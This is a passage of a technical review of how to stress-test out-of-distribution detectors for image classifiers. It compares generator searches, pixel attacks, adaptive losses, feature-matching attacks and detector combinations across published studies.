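With outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, the black-box search found cartoon faces that the WideResNet accepted as known inputs in 63% of runs, compared with 13% for the white-box search. The black-box search also succeeded more often with the DenseNet (75% versus 41%) and in a further test with images of church buildings (62% versus 27%).

Knowing the gradients can't make an attacker weaker, since the attacker could ignore them and run the black-box search. The true white-box success rate for cartoon faces is therefore at least about 63%, and the gradient search reached only 13% because it searched poorly. One likely reason is that outlier exposure trains the classifier to give flat probabilities on unfamiliar images, so a small change to the face hardly changes the output and the gradient is little help. The black-box search, Powell's method, searches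 along whole lines through the latent space and can jump across a flat stretch. It also had five times as many tries.

Results with a second optimiser support this explanation. The white-box searches used plain gradient descent, in which a small gradient produces a small step. Hu and Pang repeated some of them with Adam, which rescales the steps. With real faces and the same loss, the success rate rose from 27% to 49% against outlier exposure, from 86% to 99% against ATOM and from 96% to 99% against ODIN.

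The choice of loss mattered even more. Two losses measure the absolute or squared difference between the classifier's output on the generated face and its output on a real image of the target class. A third is the one-hot cross-entropy that Lin and colleagues proposed for testing detectors. Two more add a term to the squared difference. One, designed for outlier exposure, rewards a high MSP, and the other penalises ATOM's extra class. The table gives white-box success with real faces on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, using plain gradient descent throughout.

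| Loss | ODIN | Outlier exposure | ATOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | 91% | 55% | 93% |
| Squared difference | 96% | 27% | 86% |
| One-hot cross-entropy | 75% | 37% | 16% |
| Squared difference, rewarding a high MSP | – | 44% | – |
| Squared difference, penalising the extra class | – | – | 75% |

Against ATOM, the one-hot loss had a success rate of 16% and the absolute-difference loss reached 93%, so a tester who used only the one-hot loss might have called ATOM robust. Against outlier exposure, including the detector's own score in the loss raised the success rate from 27% to 44%, but the simpler absolute-difference loss did better still. Each figure is a lower bound on what a search can find, so a low rate needs checking with several losses and optimisers.

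### Sampling the most familiar unknown images

An earlier test used random sampling to avoid getting stuck. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, trained one StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, on photographs of house numbers and another on photographs of celebrities' faces. Both are unknown to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Their search assigns every latent z a probability

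p(z) ∝ exp(−f(G(z)) / T)

where f is the detector's score for how unfamiliar the image looks, and T is a constant called the temperature. Latents whose images look familiar to the detector get a high probability, so drawing samples from this distribution tends to find false acceptances.

The search draws samples with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It starts from a random latent, shifts it slightly at random and generates the new image. If the detector scores the new image as more familiar, the search moves there. If the image scores as less familiar by Δ, the search still moves there with probability exp(−Δ/T). Yoon and colleagues set T to 1 and scaled each detector's scores to a standard deviation of 1 on known images, so the search accepts 37% of proposed steps that reduce familiarity by one standard deviation. Accepting some of these steps lets the search leave a face or number that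 no small change would make more familiar.

They ran 5,000 searches of 2,000 steps each and kept the most familiar image from every search. The method uses only the detector's scores, but it requires ten million of them for each detector and set of unknowns.

Four of the detectors threshold the MSP of classifiers trained to be unconfident on example unknowns. Yoon and colleagues describe CEDA, ACET and GOOD as also trained to withstand small pixel changes. For comparison, they altered the real photographs directly, by changing pixels slightly, by rotating, shifting or stretching the picture, or by changing its colours. The table gives the AUROC for house numbers.

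| Detector | Real photographs | Altered pixels | Rotated or stretched | Recoloured | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| CEDA | 0.987 | 0.690 | 0.636 | 0.912 | 0.435 |
| ACET | 0.966 | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.868 | 0.425 |
| GOOD | 0.943 | 0.714 | 0.565 | 0.664 | 0.515 |

With generated faces, the AUROC was somewhat higher, from 0.570 for GOOD to 0.736 for outlier exposure.

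These AUROCs are more useful than those criticised earlier, because every search ran for its full length and none of the failures dropped out. They also put a limit on how well a detector can have done at the usual threshold. A rejected unknown image scores below at least 95% of the known images. If the detector accepts a share a of the unknown images, the AUROC is therefore at least 0.95 × (1 − a), which gives

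a ≥ 1 − AUROC / 0.95

The outlier exposure detector's AUROC of 0.620 means that it accepted at least 35% of the generated house numbers. The ACET detector accepted at least 55%.

Yoon and colleagues also ranked the most familiar unknown image against 10,000 known test images. With outlier exposure, the most familiar generated house number had an average rank of 1,774 over five repetitions, so it looked more familiar than about 8,200 of the known images. With CEDA, it looked more familiar than all of them. Real house numbers were also falsely accepted. A threshold that passes 95% of the known images accepts anything with a rank below 9,500, and the most familiar real house number ranked 5,636 with outlier exposure. Even CSI, which had the highest AUROC on house numbers (0.998), gave one of them a rank of 8,208 and would therefore accept it at that threshold.

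Like Hu and Pang's study, this one has no control using unoptimised images from the same GAN. Its figures therefore combine the effects of the generated images' style, choosing the best of up to 2,000 tries, and guiding the search with the detector's scores. Some searches also ended in parts of the latent space where the GAN produces noise instead of a house number or a face. Yoon and colleagues found no way to prevent this and kept the images, since noise is an unknown input too. Noise images that the detector accepts do count as false acceptances, but they reveal little about natural variation.

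The rotated and stretched photographs avoid these problems because they involve no GAN. Turning ordinary house numbers by up to 45 degrees or moving them by up to ten pixels lowered the AUROC for outlier exposure from 0.997 to 0.751. ACET kept an AUROC of 0.905 when pixels were altered, but this resistance didn't carry over well to rotated or stretched photographs, where its AUROC was 0.753.

### What the failures have in common

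The images a search finds can show what a detector relies on. Yoon and colleagues report that ACET tended to accept generated faces with a certain facial expression. A detector based on distances between features accepted pink or cyan images with high confidence, and another distance-based detector, SSD, repeatedly accepted faces of blonde white women. A developer can follow up on such a pattern by collecting more real images with the same property.

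Yoon and colleagues tested whether failures transfer by passing the images found against one detector to the others. Failures transferred most readily between similar detectors. Outlier exposure, CEDA, ACET and GOOD, which all use a classifier's confidence, shared many failures. CSI combines several scores from a network trained without class labels. It and outlier exposure mostly rejected the worst images found against each other. Two weaker detectors accepted images found against almost any of the others.

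An attacker who can't query the real detector should therefore find a stand-in useful if it was trained in a similar way, but may not if it works on a different principle. The results also give some reason to combine detectors of different kinds, though images found by searching against one detector don't show what a search against both at once would find.

Tests with diffusion models are hard to find, even among papers from 2025 and 2026. Recent studies run searches that resemble the proposed test, steering a diffusion model with a classifier or a detector, but they use the images to train a better detector rather than to count how often a fixed one fails. *GOOD* (2025), unrelated to the detector of the same name, guides the denoising with a classifier and trains on the resulting unknown images. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a detector's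 score as the loss while a diffusion model repaints known images.

### The missing test of false rejection

There is much less evidence from generated images about false rejection. The studies by Hu and Pang and by Yoon and colleagues searched only for unknown images that look known, so neither tests the uniform-loss half of the proposal.

The closest measurements come from searches that alter the pixels of known photographs to fool the detector, and from tests on known objects in unusual styles, where the changes are larger and more natural.

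### Altered pixels in both directions

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tested existing detectors by altering the known images, the unknown images or both. They changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, in ten steps (100 for ATOM) that followed the gradient of the detector's own score, and averaged the AUROC over eight sets of unknown images. A similar experiment in *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (2024) used the entropy of the class probabilities as the score. All figures in the table are for CIFAR-10.

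| Detector | No change | Known images altered | Unknown images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, MSP | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Classifier trained on altered known images, MSP | 0.735 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.174 |
| ALOE, MSP | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| Entropy score | 0.899 | 0.474 | 0.138 | 0.027 |

Chen and colleagues' training method, ALOE, uses altered images of both kinds. They tested it with changes of 1/255, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue is too small, because a change of 8/255 still doesn't alter what people see. At 8/255, ALOE did better than random guessing when only one kind of image was altered, but worse when both were.

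The column for altered known images comes closest to measuring false rejection. For the Vision Transformer, the AUROC fell from 0.975 to 0.448, so an altered picture of a known object scored lower than an ordinary picture of an unknown one more often than not. For ATOM, it fell to 0.156. The only altered images in ATOM's training are of unknown objects, which left it almost undefended against altered images of known ones. Hu and Pang's tests of ATOM could not have revealed this weakness because they did not include a search for false rejections.

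For all six classifiers with an MSP detector in the study by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, altering the unknown images lowered the AUROC more than altering the known ones. But the AUROC is a poor guide to whether false acceptances are easier to cause than false rejections. The invented detector from the beginning has a threshold of 0.62, and its five unknown images score 0.92, 0.71, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.33. If an attacker lowers the scores of all twenty known images to 0.60, the detector rejects every one of them. The AUROC is still 0.60, which is above chance, because each known image scores higher than three of the five unknown ones.

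A lower limit on the rejections is possible if one knows how many ordinary unknown images the detector accepts. Call this share b, and let r be the share of altered known images that it rejects. Every known image that still passes scores higher than all the rejected unknown ones, so the AUROC is at least (1 − r)(1 − b), and

r ≥ 1 − AUROC / (1 − b)

If b were 10%, the detector on the Vision Transformer would have rejected at least 50% of the altered known images, and ATOM at least 83%. The 10% is an assumption because Azizmalayeri and colleagues report only the AUROC.

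They also checked whether an attack on the classifier is a good test of the detector. OSAD, a defence that its developers had tested with such an attack, had an AUROC of 0.827 on unaltered images. Altering the known images to cause wrong labels lowered it only to 0.813, but altering them to lower the detector's score lowered it to 0.544. This agrees with the earlier warning against reusing a misclassification loss.

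The warning also applies to *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025), which tested a dozen detectors with five pixel attacks from a software package for attacking classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the entropy score accepted 32% of ordinary unknown images and 95% under a standard gradient attack. For a detector based on the nearest training images, the rate rose from 18% to 78%. Attacks aimed at the detector's score would probably cause even more errors.

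Li and colleagues don't separate the two directions in these averages. If they recalculated the threshold so that 95% of the altered known images pass, as the definition of FPR95 implies, the rise could come from lower scores on known images, higher scores on unknown ones, or both. A deployed detector keeps its threshold, so it would falsely reject known images whose scores fell below it. The five attacks are also not fully independent evidence, because two of them give identical results for three of the scores, including entropy.

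### How well pixel attacks predict a generator search

Pixel attacks have a clear advantage as evidence because they leave the content of a photograph intact, so the rejected images are known inputs that the detector should have accepted. But an attacker can set each of the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image separately, while the search by Yoon and colleagues could change only 64 numbers, so a pixel attack may produce images that the generator cannot.

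For house numbers, a detector's AUROC under the pixel attack was a poor guide to its AUROC with generated images, even though both attacks tried to cause false acceptances. ATOM scored 0.992 under the pixel attack and 0.616 with generated images, while CSI scored 0.630 and 0.893. The pixel attack was fairly weak, since it used no gradients and changed each value by at most 1% of its range. A stronger one would not remove the disagreement over CSI, which already scored lower under the pixel attack.

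The same is probably true of false rejection. The pixel attacks show that low-scoring images exist very close to ordinary pictures of known things, but they don't measure how often a search through a generator will find one. A detector that withstands these attacks may still reject a strawberry seen from an unusual angle.

### Known objects in unusual styles

Changes of angle, lighting and style are closer to what a text-to-image model can vary. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of detectors, tested how well detectors cope with such changes. The known test images usually resemble the training images. The paper's "full-spectrum" setting adds pictures of the same classes that look different, such as a blurry dog, which the detector should still accept.

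The ImageNet tests used three collections of known images. They included 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption at five levels of severity. ImageNet-R shows 200 of the ImageNet classes in other styles, such as drawings, and ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. The unknown images were the same as in the usual setting, so any drop in performance comes from the change in known images.

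In the usual setting, the MSP on a ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.76 for unknown images that are hard to detect and 0.85 for easier ones. Zhang and colleagues report that the full-spectrum setting is very difficult for every current approach. They also found that training on artificially varied images helps in both settings, though the gain can be small. One such method, AugMix, raised the MSP's AUROC in the usual setting by about 0.015.

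*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested detectors on images from ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, which show known objects with a corrupted or unfamiliar appearance. For all the detectors, these images tended to score lower than images of new classes. A threshold strict enough to reject most new objects would therefore reject a great many of these known ones, although nobody had searched for images with low scores.

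Researchers disagree about whether such rejections are errors. According to *ImageNet-OOD*, a 2020 study counted every image with a changed appearance as unknown, so a detector would be right to reject a drawing of a dog. Later researchers objected that a classifier should learn to recognise the dog, and counted the drawing as known. A third view is that the detector should accept the drawing if the classifier labels it correctly, but that rejecting it should not count as an error if the classifier would have mislabelled it.

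Here, any image of a known class counts as a known input, which agrees with the second view. But the third view is closer to what a user cares about, and a tester can apply both views by recording the classifier's top label for each false rejection. Rejecting an image of a strawberry loses a correct answer if the top label was "strawberry", but prevents a mistake if it was "lipstick".

These results are a better guide than pixel attacks to the kind of change a generator makes, but they are a worse guide to the failure rate because they involve no search. Optimising the image should produce more false rejections than the collections contain, though how many more depends on the generator and on how long the picture stays recognisable. A search may also succeed just by making a photograph look like a drawing, so a tester should check how often the detector rejects ordinary drawings of the same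 object before attributing such a rejection to the search.

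## Replacing the confidence score

The MSP uses only part of what a classifier computes about an image, so an obvious remedy is to keep the classifier unchanged and calculate a different score from it. The developer picks a score s(x) that tends to be higher for known images and sets the threshold τ as usual.

The tester then has to change the loss as well. In an adaptive test, the loss targets the detector actually in use. For any score with a gradient, suitable losses are

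- for false acceptance, the larger of 0 and τ + κ − s(x)
- for false rejection, the larger of 0 and s(x) − τ + κ

where κ is again a small safety margin. If the tester keeps the one-hot and uniform losses, a low failure rate may only mean that the search pushed on the wrong quantity.

### Scores based on the logits

The maximum logit score is the highest logit, M = maxₖ fₖ. The energy score, as *SABRE* (2026) describes it in a study of how to choose between detectors, combines all the logits:

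E = ln Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Some papers call −E the energy. M and E never differ by more than ln K, and the MSP equals exp(M − E). Adding a constant to every logit raises M and E but leaves the MSP unchanged, so M and E reflect the overall level of the logits, while the MSP does not.

ODIN is a modified MSP. It divides the logits by a temperature T of up to 1,000, and shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the confidence:

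x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ ln maxₖ pₖ(x; T)), s(x) = maxₖ pₖ(x̃; T)

Here pₖ(x; T) is the softmax probability computed from the logits divided by T. The purpose of both changes is to widen the gap between known and unknown images. Without the pixel shift, and with a large T, the score is approximately

s(x) ≈ 1/K + (M − f̄)/(KT)

where f̄ is the mean logit, so ODIN ranks images by how far the highest logit exceeds the mean. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, which introduced ODIN, claimed that it cut the share of unknown images accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%. That advantage did not carry over to the averages in *RankOOD*, where ODIN did worse than the MSP.

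The table compares these scores on some invented logits for three classes.

| Logits | MSP | M | E | M − f̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 12, 11, 10 | 0.67 | 12 | 12.4 | 1 |
| −8, −20, −20 | 1.00 | −8 | −8.0 | 8 |
| 12, 12, 12 | 0.33 | 12 | 13.1 | 0 |

Suppose a detector accepts an image when M or E is at least 5. It rejects an image with logits −8, −20 and −20, although these nearly minimise the one-hot loss. Logits of 12, 12 and 12 minimise the uniform loss, yet the detector accepts the image. Getting either loss as low as possible therefore doesn't guarantee the intended error.

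Equal logits give the lowest ODIN score, so the uniform loss still works against ODIN if the search gets close enough to the loss's minimum. A tie between two classes may not lower the ODIN score enough. With ten classes, two logits of 12 and eight of 0 give an MSP of 0.5, and the largest logit is 9.6 above the mean. One logit of 10 and nine of 0 give an MSP of 0.9996, but the largest logit is only 9.0 above the mean. ODIN can therefore accept a tied image that an MSP detector would reject.

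The adaptive losses raise or lower M, E or the full ODIN score. The derivative of E with respect to fₖ is pₖ, and these derivatives add up to 1, so the gradient at the logits never vanishes. The gradient of the MSP does vanish for very confident images, so the energy score is easier to attack in this respect. For false rejections, lowering E works better than lowering M near a tie because it pushes down all the leading classes at once.

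### Scores based on the features

Other scores use the features z, the activations in the last hidden layer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far they are from the centre of the nearest known class:

d(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the mean feature vector of the training images in class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix, usually shared by all classes. The inverse of Σ gives more weight to deviations in directions where known images vary little. The detector rejects an image if d is too large, so s(x) is −d(x). The rationale in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) is that altered images tend to lie far from natural ones in feature space.

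A nearest-neighbour detector skips the class centres and compares the image with individual training images. A common version first scales all feature vectors to length 1:

r(x) = the k-th smallest value of ‖z/‖z‖ − zᵢ/‖zᵢ‖‖ over the training images i

Too large a value of r leads to rejection.

The one-hot loss can make a Mahalanobis detector more likely to reject an image. For example, if there are two classes and a single feature, with known images spread around −3 and 3 with a variance of 1, the 95% threshold is a squared distance of about 3.84. A search that raises the confidence in the second class may push the feature to 15, where the classifier's confidence is almost 1 but the squared distance is 144. A search for equal confidence in both classes ends at 0, where the squared distance is 9 and the detector rejects the image. If the centres are at −1.5 and 1.5 instead, the squared distance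 at 0 is 2.25, and the detector accepts the image.

The nearest-neighbour score depends only on the direction of z. The one-hot loss often turns z towards the typical direction of a class, which helps an unknown image be accepted. But the uniform loss can flatten the probabilities just by shrinking z, which doesn't change the score. An adaptive search for false rejections has to turn z away from all the training images, and one for false acceptances has to turn it towards some of them.

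On ordinary unknown images, the ranking of these scores depends on the benchmark. In the earlier comparison on five test sets, a distance-based score did worse than the MSP. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that, for every classifier, a score from the Mahalanobis family was the best of 21 or within 2.3 percentage points of the best on their mislabelled ImageNet images. But every combination of score and classifier accepted at least 64.4% of these unknown images.

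### Giving an unknown image the features of a known one

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020) argue in *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* that a search can defeat all these scores by giving an unknown image the same features z = f(x) as a known one. This deliberately creates the feature overlap that Pearce and colleagues described. Any score d(z) is then the same for both images, so replacing the formula for d can't help.

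Such pairs of images must be common, because a classifier compresses its input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, which ResNet-18 reduces to 512 features. There are about 2^1,204,224 possible images and at most about 2^16,384 feature vectors, so huge numbers of images must share the same features. For a single linear layer with weight matrix W, such pairs are easy to construct, since adding any η with Wη = 0 to the image leaves the output unchanged.

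The experiments are more convincing than the count, which doesn't by itself establish that the detector is unreliable. In principle, every image with the features of a strawberry photograph could also show a strawberry. Liang and colleagues argue that unknown images would cover nearly the whole feature space if they were spread over it evenly, but there is no reason to expect a trained classifier to spread them evenly.

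Their search starts from an unknown image, adds a little random noise and then changes the pixels to minimise

‖f(x_out) − f(x_in)‖²

where x_in is a known image. After each step, it brings the total change back within a fixed limit. Liang and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs as targets and started from a chest X-ray, a CT scan of a lung or random noise. For most targets, the average remaining difference in features was below 0.1% of the largest feature value. The changes to the scans were small, at most about 1.3% of the pixel range on a root-mean-square average.

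The AUROC of the MSP was 0.500 on both classifiers tested when the search started from noise, and between 0.633 and 0.651 when it started from the scans. The researchers tested nine detection methods in all and described their AUROCs as close to 0.5. ODIN scored 0.500 at all sixteen settings tried on CIFAR-10. A Mahalanobis detector also scored 0.500 when the search matched its score directly.

An AUROC of 0.5 understates this failure. Each image is altered to match the score of one known image, so a perfect attack makes the two sets of scores identical. At the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of known images, the detector then accepts 95% of the unknown images too. If the search matched only the scores of the most familiar known images, the AUROC would fall towards 0.

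The argument should also work in the other direction. A search could start from a picture of a strawberry and give it the features of an unknown image that the detector rejects. Liang and colleagues did not test this.

### Can a realistic generator reach those features?

A search through a generator has far less freedom than a search over pixels. Yoon and colleagues searched over 64 numbers, which would not generally be enough to match 512 features exactly. But a detector accepts a region of feature space, so false acceptance doesn't require an exact match. Their search found generated faces that distance-based detectors accepted, so a realistic generator can at least sometimes reach that region.

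The picture may become less realistic during the search. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) compared SD-NAE with a new method on ordinary misclassification. One third of SD-NAE's wrong labels had a confidence above 90%, but these were mainly on distorted, unrecognisable images. With the new method the share was half, and the pictures stayed closer to their original class. The comparison comes from a paper proposing a rival method and concerns confidence instead of features, but it suggests that the choice of search affects how far a picture can be pushed while staying realistic.

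The search can also turn an unknown image into a known one. JEM, one of the classifiers Liang and colleagues attacked, also learns what its training images look like. When they started from noise, many of the results resembled CIFAR-10 images, which a detector should accept. When they started from a colour spiral instead, the search produced strange pictures that fit none of the classes, and the AUROC of the MSP on these was 0.513. So even for JEM, unknown images could be given the features of known ones, but the result depended on the starting image.

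The argument does not apply to scores that use the image as well as its features. An autoencoder, for example, reconstructs an image from the features and measures how much it differs from the original. If an X-ray has the features of a strawberry photograph, the autoencoder produces a strawberry, and the large difference makes the X-ray detectable. An adaptive search could minimise that difference directly, but Liang and colleagues did not try this. They did attack Glow, which estimates how likely an image is without reducing the number of dimensions. Targeting its score gave an AUROC of 0.500, so avoiding compression is not enough to prevent the attack. The one detector they could not break includes a density model of the pixels.

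### Images that only the classifier recognises

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) compared the scores on the same images. He started with photographs that a classifier labelled correctly and changed them until people could no longer recognise them, while keeping the classifier's label. The search minimises the one-hot loss for the original class and keeps the image at least a chosen distance from the photograph. The final image shows no recognisable object, so a detector that accepts it makes a false acceptance.

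On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 kept its original label for every altered image, with a confidence of about 1.0. Five people, choosing among the ten classes and "cannot tell", labelled 85% of the original photographs correctly but only 8% of the most heavily altered images, though the 8% is based on just 12 judgements. A second classifier, which was not used in the search, still recognised 48.5% of these images, so some traces of the objects remain.

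Borji set each detector's threshold to reject 5% of unaltered photographs. At these thresholds, the MSP and energy detectors accepted all the altered images. The one-hot loss can in theory raise the MSP without raising the energy score, but it evidently raised both here. Distance-based detectors varied: the Mahalanobis detector rejected all the altered images, while a nearest-neighbour detector using cosine similarity rejected none.

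The adaptive version of the search adds the Mahalanobis distance to the loss:

−ln p_y(x) + λ d(x)

where y is the original class. With λ at 0.001, the share of images that the Mahalanobis detector rejected fell from 100% to 0%, while the classifier kept its label on all of them. The images were no closer to the original photographs than before. A second Mahalanobis detector, which Borji fitted to separate data, failed as well, so the attacker doesn't need the exact detector. Too large a penalty does harm the attack. At a λ of 0.05, only 77% of images kept their label, and at 1, only 11%.

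The people in the pilot study rated images made without the penalty. The adapted images are probably just as hard to recognise, since they are equally far from the photographs, but distance is an imperfect measure of how recognisable an image is. Borji also changed pixels directly, so the result doesn't show how often a generator would produce such images.

The Mahalanobis detector was weaker on a small Vision Transformer, where it rejected at most 50% of the images even without adaptation. A version with a separate covariance matrix for each class seemed to withstand the adaptive search, but only because Borji had mistakenly set its threshold on the same images used to fit it. On new photographs, it rejected 77% of known inputs. With a correct threshold, it too missed all the adapted images.

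### Checking whether a prediction is stable

Another kind of score tests whether the label survives small changes to the image. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, make six altered copies of every image. They rotate it by two degrees, brighten it, add noise, raise the contrast, blur it and compress it as a JPEG file. The consistency score is

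C = ½S + ½(1 − D)

where S is the share of copies that keep the original label and D is the average change in the MSP.

They tested it on 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers with pixel attacks that cause wrong labels. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing unaltered images from attacked ones and for distinguishing known images from ordinary unknown ones.

| Score | Attack, 2/255 | Attack, 8/255 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
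|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.370 | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Energy | 0.366 | 0.022 | 0.889 | 0.853 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.723 | 0.875 | 0.889 | 0.801 |
| Consistency | 0.829 | 0.726 | 0.841 | 0.844 |

The MSP falls below chance because the attack makes the classifier very confident in the wrong class. The attacked images still show known objects, so accepting them leads to a wrong label, not a false acceptance. On ordinary unknown images, the consistency score did slightly worse than the MSP, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

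Kalita and Singh then added a term to the attack that rewards stable predictions under the six changes. At a limit of 8/255 and with a large weight on this term, the AUROC of the consistency score fell to 0.05. But only 9% of the attacked images received a wrong label, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack, so most of the images used to compute that AUROC were failed attacks. The result with a smaller weight is more informative because 86% of the attacks succeeded. In that test, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Kalita and Singh used one loss and 20 steps, and say that a stronger attack might avoid the trade-off between causing wrong labels and keeping predictions stable.

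It's doubtful that the trade-off would hold for generated images. Blurring helps against pixel attacks because it partly removes the added noise. A giraffe whose pose makes it look like a gazelle to the classifier has no such noise to remove. Kalita and Singh also prove that a label can change only if

γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

where γ is the lead of the top logit over the runner-up and Δ is the change in the logits. Once the lead exceeds that bound for all six changes, the label is stable. A search with the one-hot loss increases the lead anyway, and an adaptive version can average the loss over the image and its altered copies. The corresponding search for false rejections would lower the consistency score directly, and small leads make that easier.

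### Combining detectors

Combining scores might work better if they fail on different images. Yoon and colleagues' transfer tests gave some support for this. *TriScore* (2026) combines the energy score with two measures of how easily a prediction changes, one based on probes near the decision boundary and the other on simple transformations. Under attacks on four ImageNet classifiers, it had a higher mean AUROC than all 15 methods it was compared with. But these attacks did not target the combined score, so the result doesn't show how well it would withstand attacks that did.

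To get an unknown image past several detectors at once, the tester adds up the false-acceptance losses:

L = Σᵢ λᵢ max(0, τᵢ + κᵢ − sᵢ(x))

The sum reaches zero only when every detector accepts the image. The weights λᵢ compensate for the different scales of the scores.

Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, measured what such a joint loss adds. Each of their detectors compares a batch of images with natural ones at one layer of a ResNet-50. When the attack matched natural features only at layer 5, the detector there flagged it in 3% of tests, but the one at layer 14 flagged it every time. When the attack matched all layers together, the detector at each layer flagged it in 0% to 3% of tests, and 97% of the images still got the wrong label the attacker wanted. Combining the results from all layers did no better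 than using the best single layer.

Kaya and colleagues also used this loss with photographs of house numbers against a single-image detector, ReAct with the energy score. With changes of at most 1% of the pixel range, the CIFAR-10 detector accepted 95% of these unknown images, up from 19%. Similarly, in Borji's experiments, a detector on an earlier layer still rejected 22% of the images when the penalty covered only the last hidden layer, but none when it covered both layers.

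These combinations use different layers of one classifier, so they are less diverse than a combination of confidence, feature distance and stability. Liang and colleagues attacked a more varied system of six separately trained classifiers by matching the logits of all six at once. The AUROC was again 0.500, but the detector still relied on only one principle.

A joint loss can worsen the results. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) found that forcing altered images to have typical softmax probabilities made the images worse. Kaya and colleagues' success rate fell from 97% to 58% when they put too much weight on avoiding detection. The effect might be larger with a generator, which has fewer numbers to adjust. If so, a combination could reduce the false acceptances a search finds, even if it doesn't eliminate them.

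### The effect on false rejections

If the system accepts an image only when every detector does, each additional detector can reject known images that the others accept. Three detectors that each reject 5% of known images will together reject between 5% and 15%. If their errors are independent, they will reject 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) combines three anomaly detectors in this way and notes that holding each one to 5% doesn't guarantee that rate for all three together.

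The developer can loosen the individual thresholds to compensate. If each detector rejects at most 1.67% of known images, the total can't exceed 5%. Suppose this makes each detector accept 20% of ordinary unknown images instead of 10% (both figures are invented). Three independent detectors would together accept only 0.8% of them, far fewer than the 10% that one detector accepts at the stricter threshold. But that gain depends on the detectors failing independently, and a joint search looks for images on which all three fail.

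*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes a less crude correction. For each score, it counts how many of n known calibration images look at least as unfamiliar as the new one, and computes

Q = (1 + count) / (1 + n)

With 999 calibration images and a count of 19, Q is 0.02. The method then rejects the image if enough of its Q values are low, using cut-offs that keep the overall false-rejection rate below a chosen limit. The limit is meant to hold for the calibration set a developer has collected, not just on average over many sets. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) sets the cut-off for a single combined score with the same aim. Its limit holds with a high probability that the developer chooses.

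Both guarantees require new known images to resemble the calibration images statistically, so they don't limit false rejections among images selected by a search. If every detector must accept an image, that search also gets easier, because it needs only one detector to reject. The tester can search against each detector separately and keep any rejected picture that still shows the known object. For example, a strawberry seen from an odd angle might keep an MSP of 0.95, but the system would reject it because its features are too far from those of the training photographs.

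## Training on generated outliers and proving bounds

A new score leaves the classifier unchanged, but a developer can also retrain the classifier on images of unknown things, and a generator can supply as many of these as needed. The test uses the uniform loss to search for images while the classifier stays fixed. The developer can use the same loss in training to adjust the classifier on fixed images until its confidence in them is low.

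### A generator trained together with the classifier

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, trained a GAN and a classifier at the same time. Their joint objective is

min_G max_D min_θ E[−ln p_y(x)] + β E[KL(u‖p(G(z)))] + E[ln D(x)] + E[ln(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here θ is the classifier's weights, D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real, and E is an average over known images x, with correct class y, or over latents z. The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second, weighted by β, is the uniform loss on generated images without its constant ln K. The last two terms are the standard adversarial objective for the generator and discriminator.

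Training repeats three updates. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones. The generator then learns to produce images that the discriminator rates as more real and the classifier gives more even class probabilities. Finally, the classifier trains on known images with their labels and on generated images with equal probabilities for all classes as the target.

Lee and colleagues wanted the generated images to lie at the edge of the known data. In an earlier two-dimensional experiment, they trained a classifier with 100 outlier points scattered over a large square, and it stayed confident in areas near the known classes. When they drew the 100 points from a smaller square around the classes, the classifier had low confidence everywhere outside the classes. They concluded that low confidence at the edge might extend outwards.

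The joint training reduced the share of scene photographs that an MSP detector accepted from 86% to 61% when the known images were CIFAR-10, and from 54% to 1% when they were house numbers. Both results look somewhat better than they should, because Lee and colleagues tuned the training settings on 1,000 images from each collection of unknowns and reported the best test result.

Both the classifier and the generator minimise the second term of the objective, so the generator learns to produce realistic images that get low confidence. This resembles a search for false rejections rather than false acceptances, which would require unknown images that get high confidence. Some of the generated images may therefore show known things. Lee and colleagues noticed that their generator still produced some digit-like images when the known classes were digits. Training a classifier to have low confidence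 on a legible 7 teaches it to reject 7s.

### Gaps at the edge and confidence beyond it

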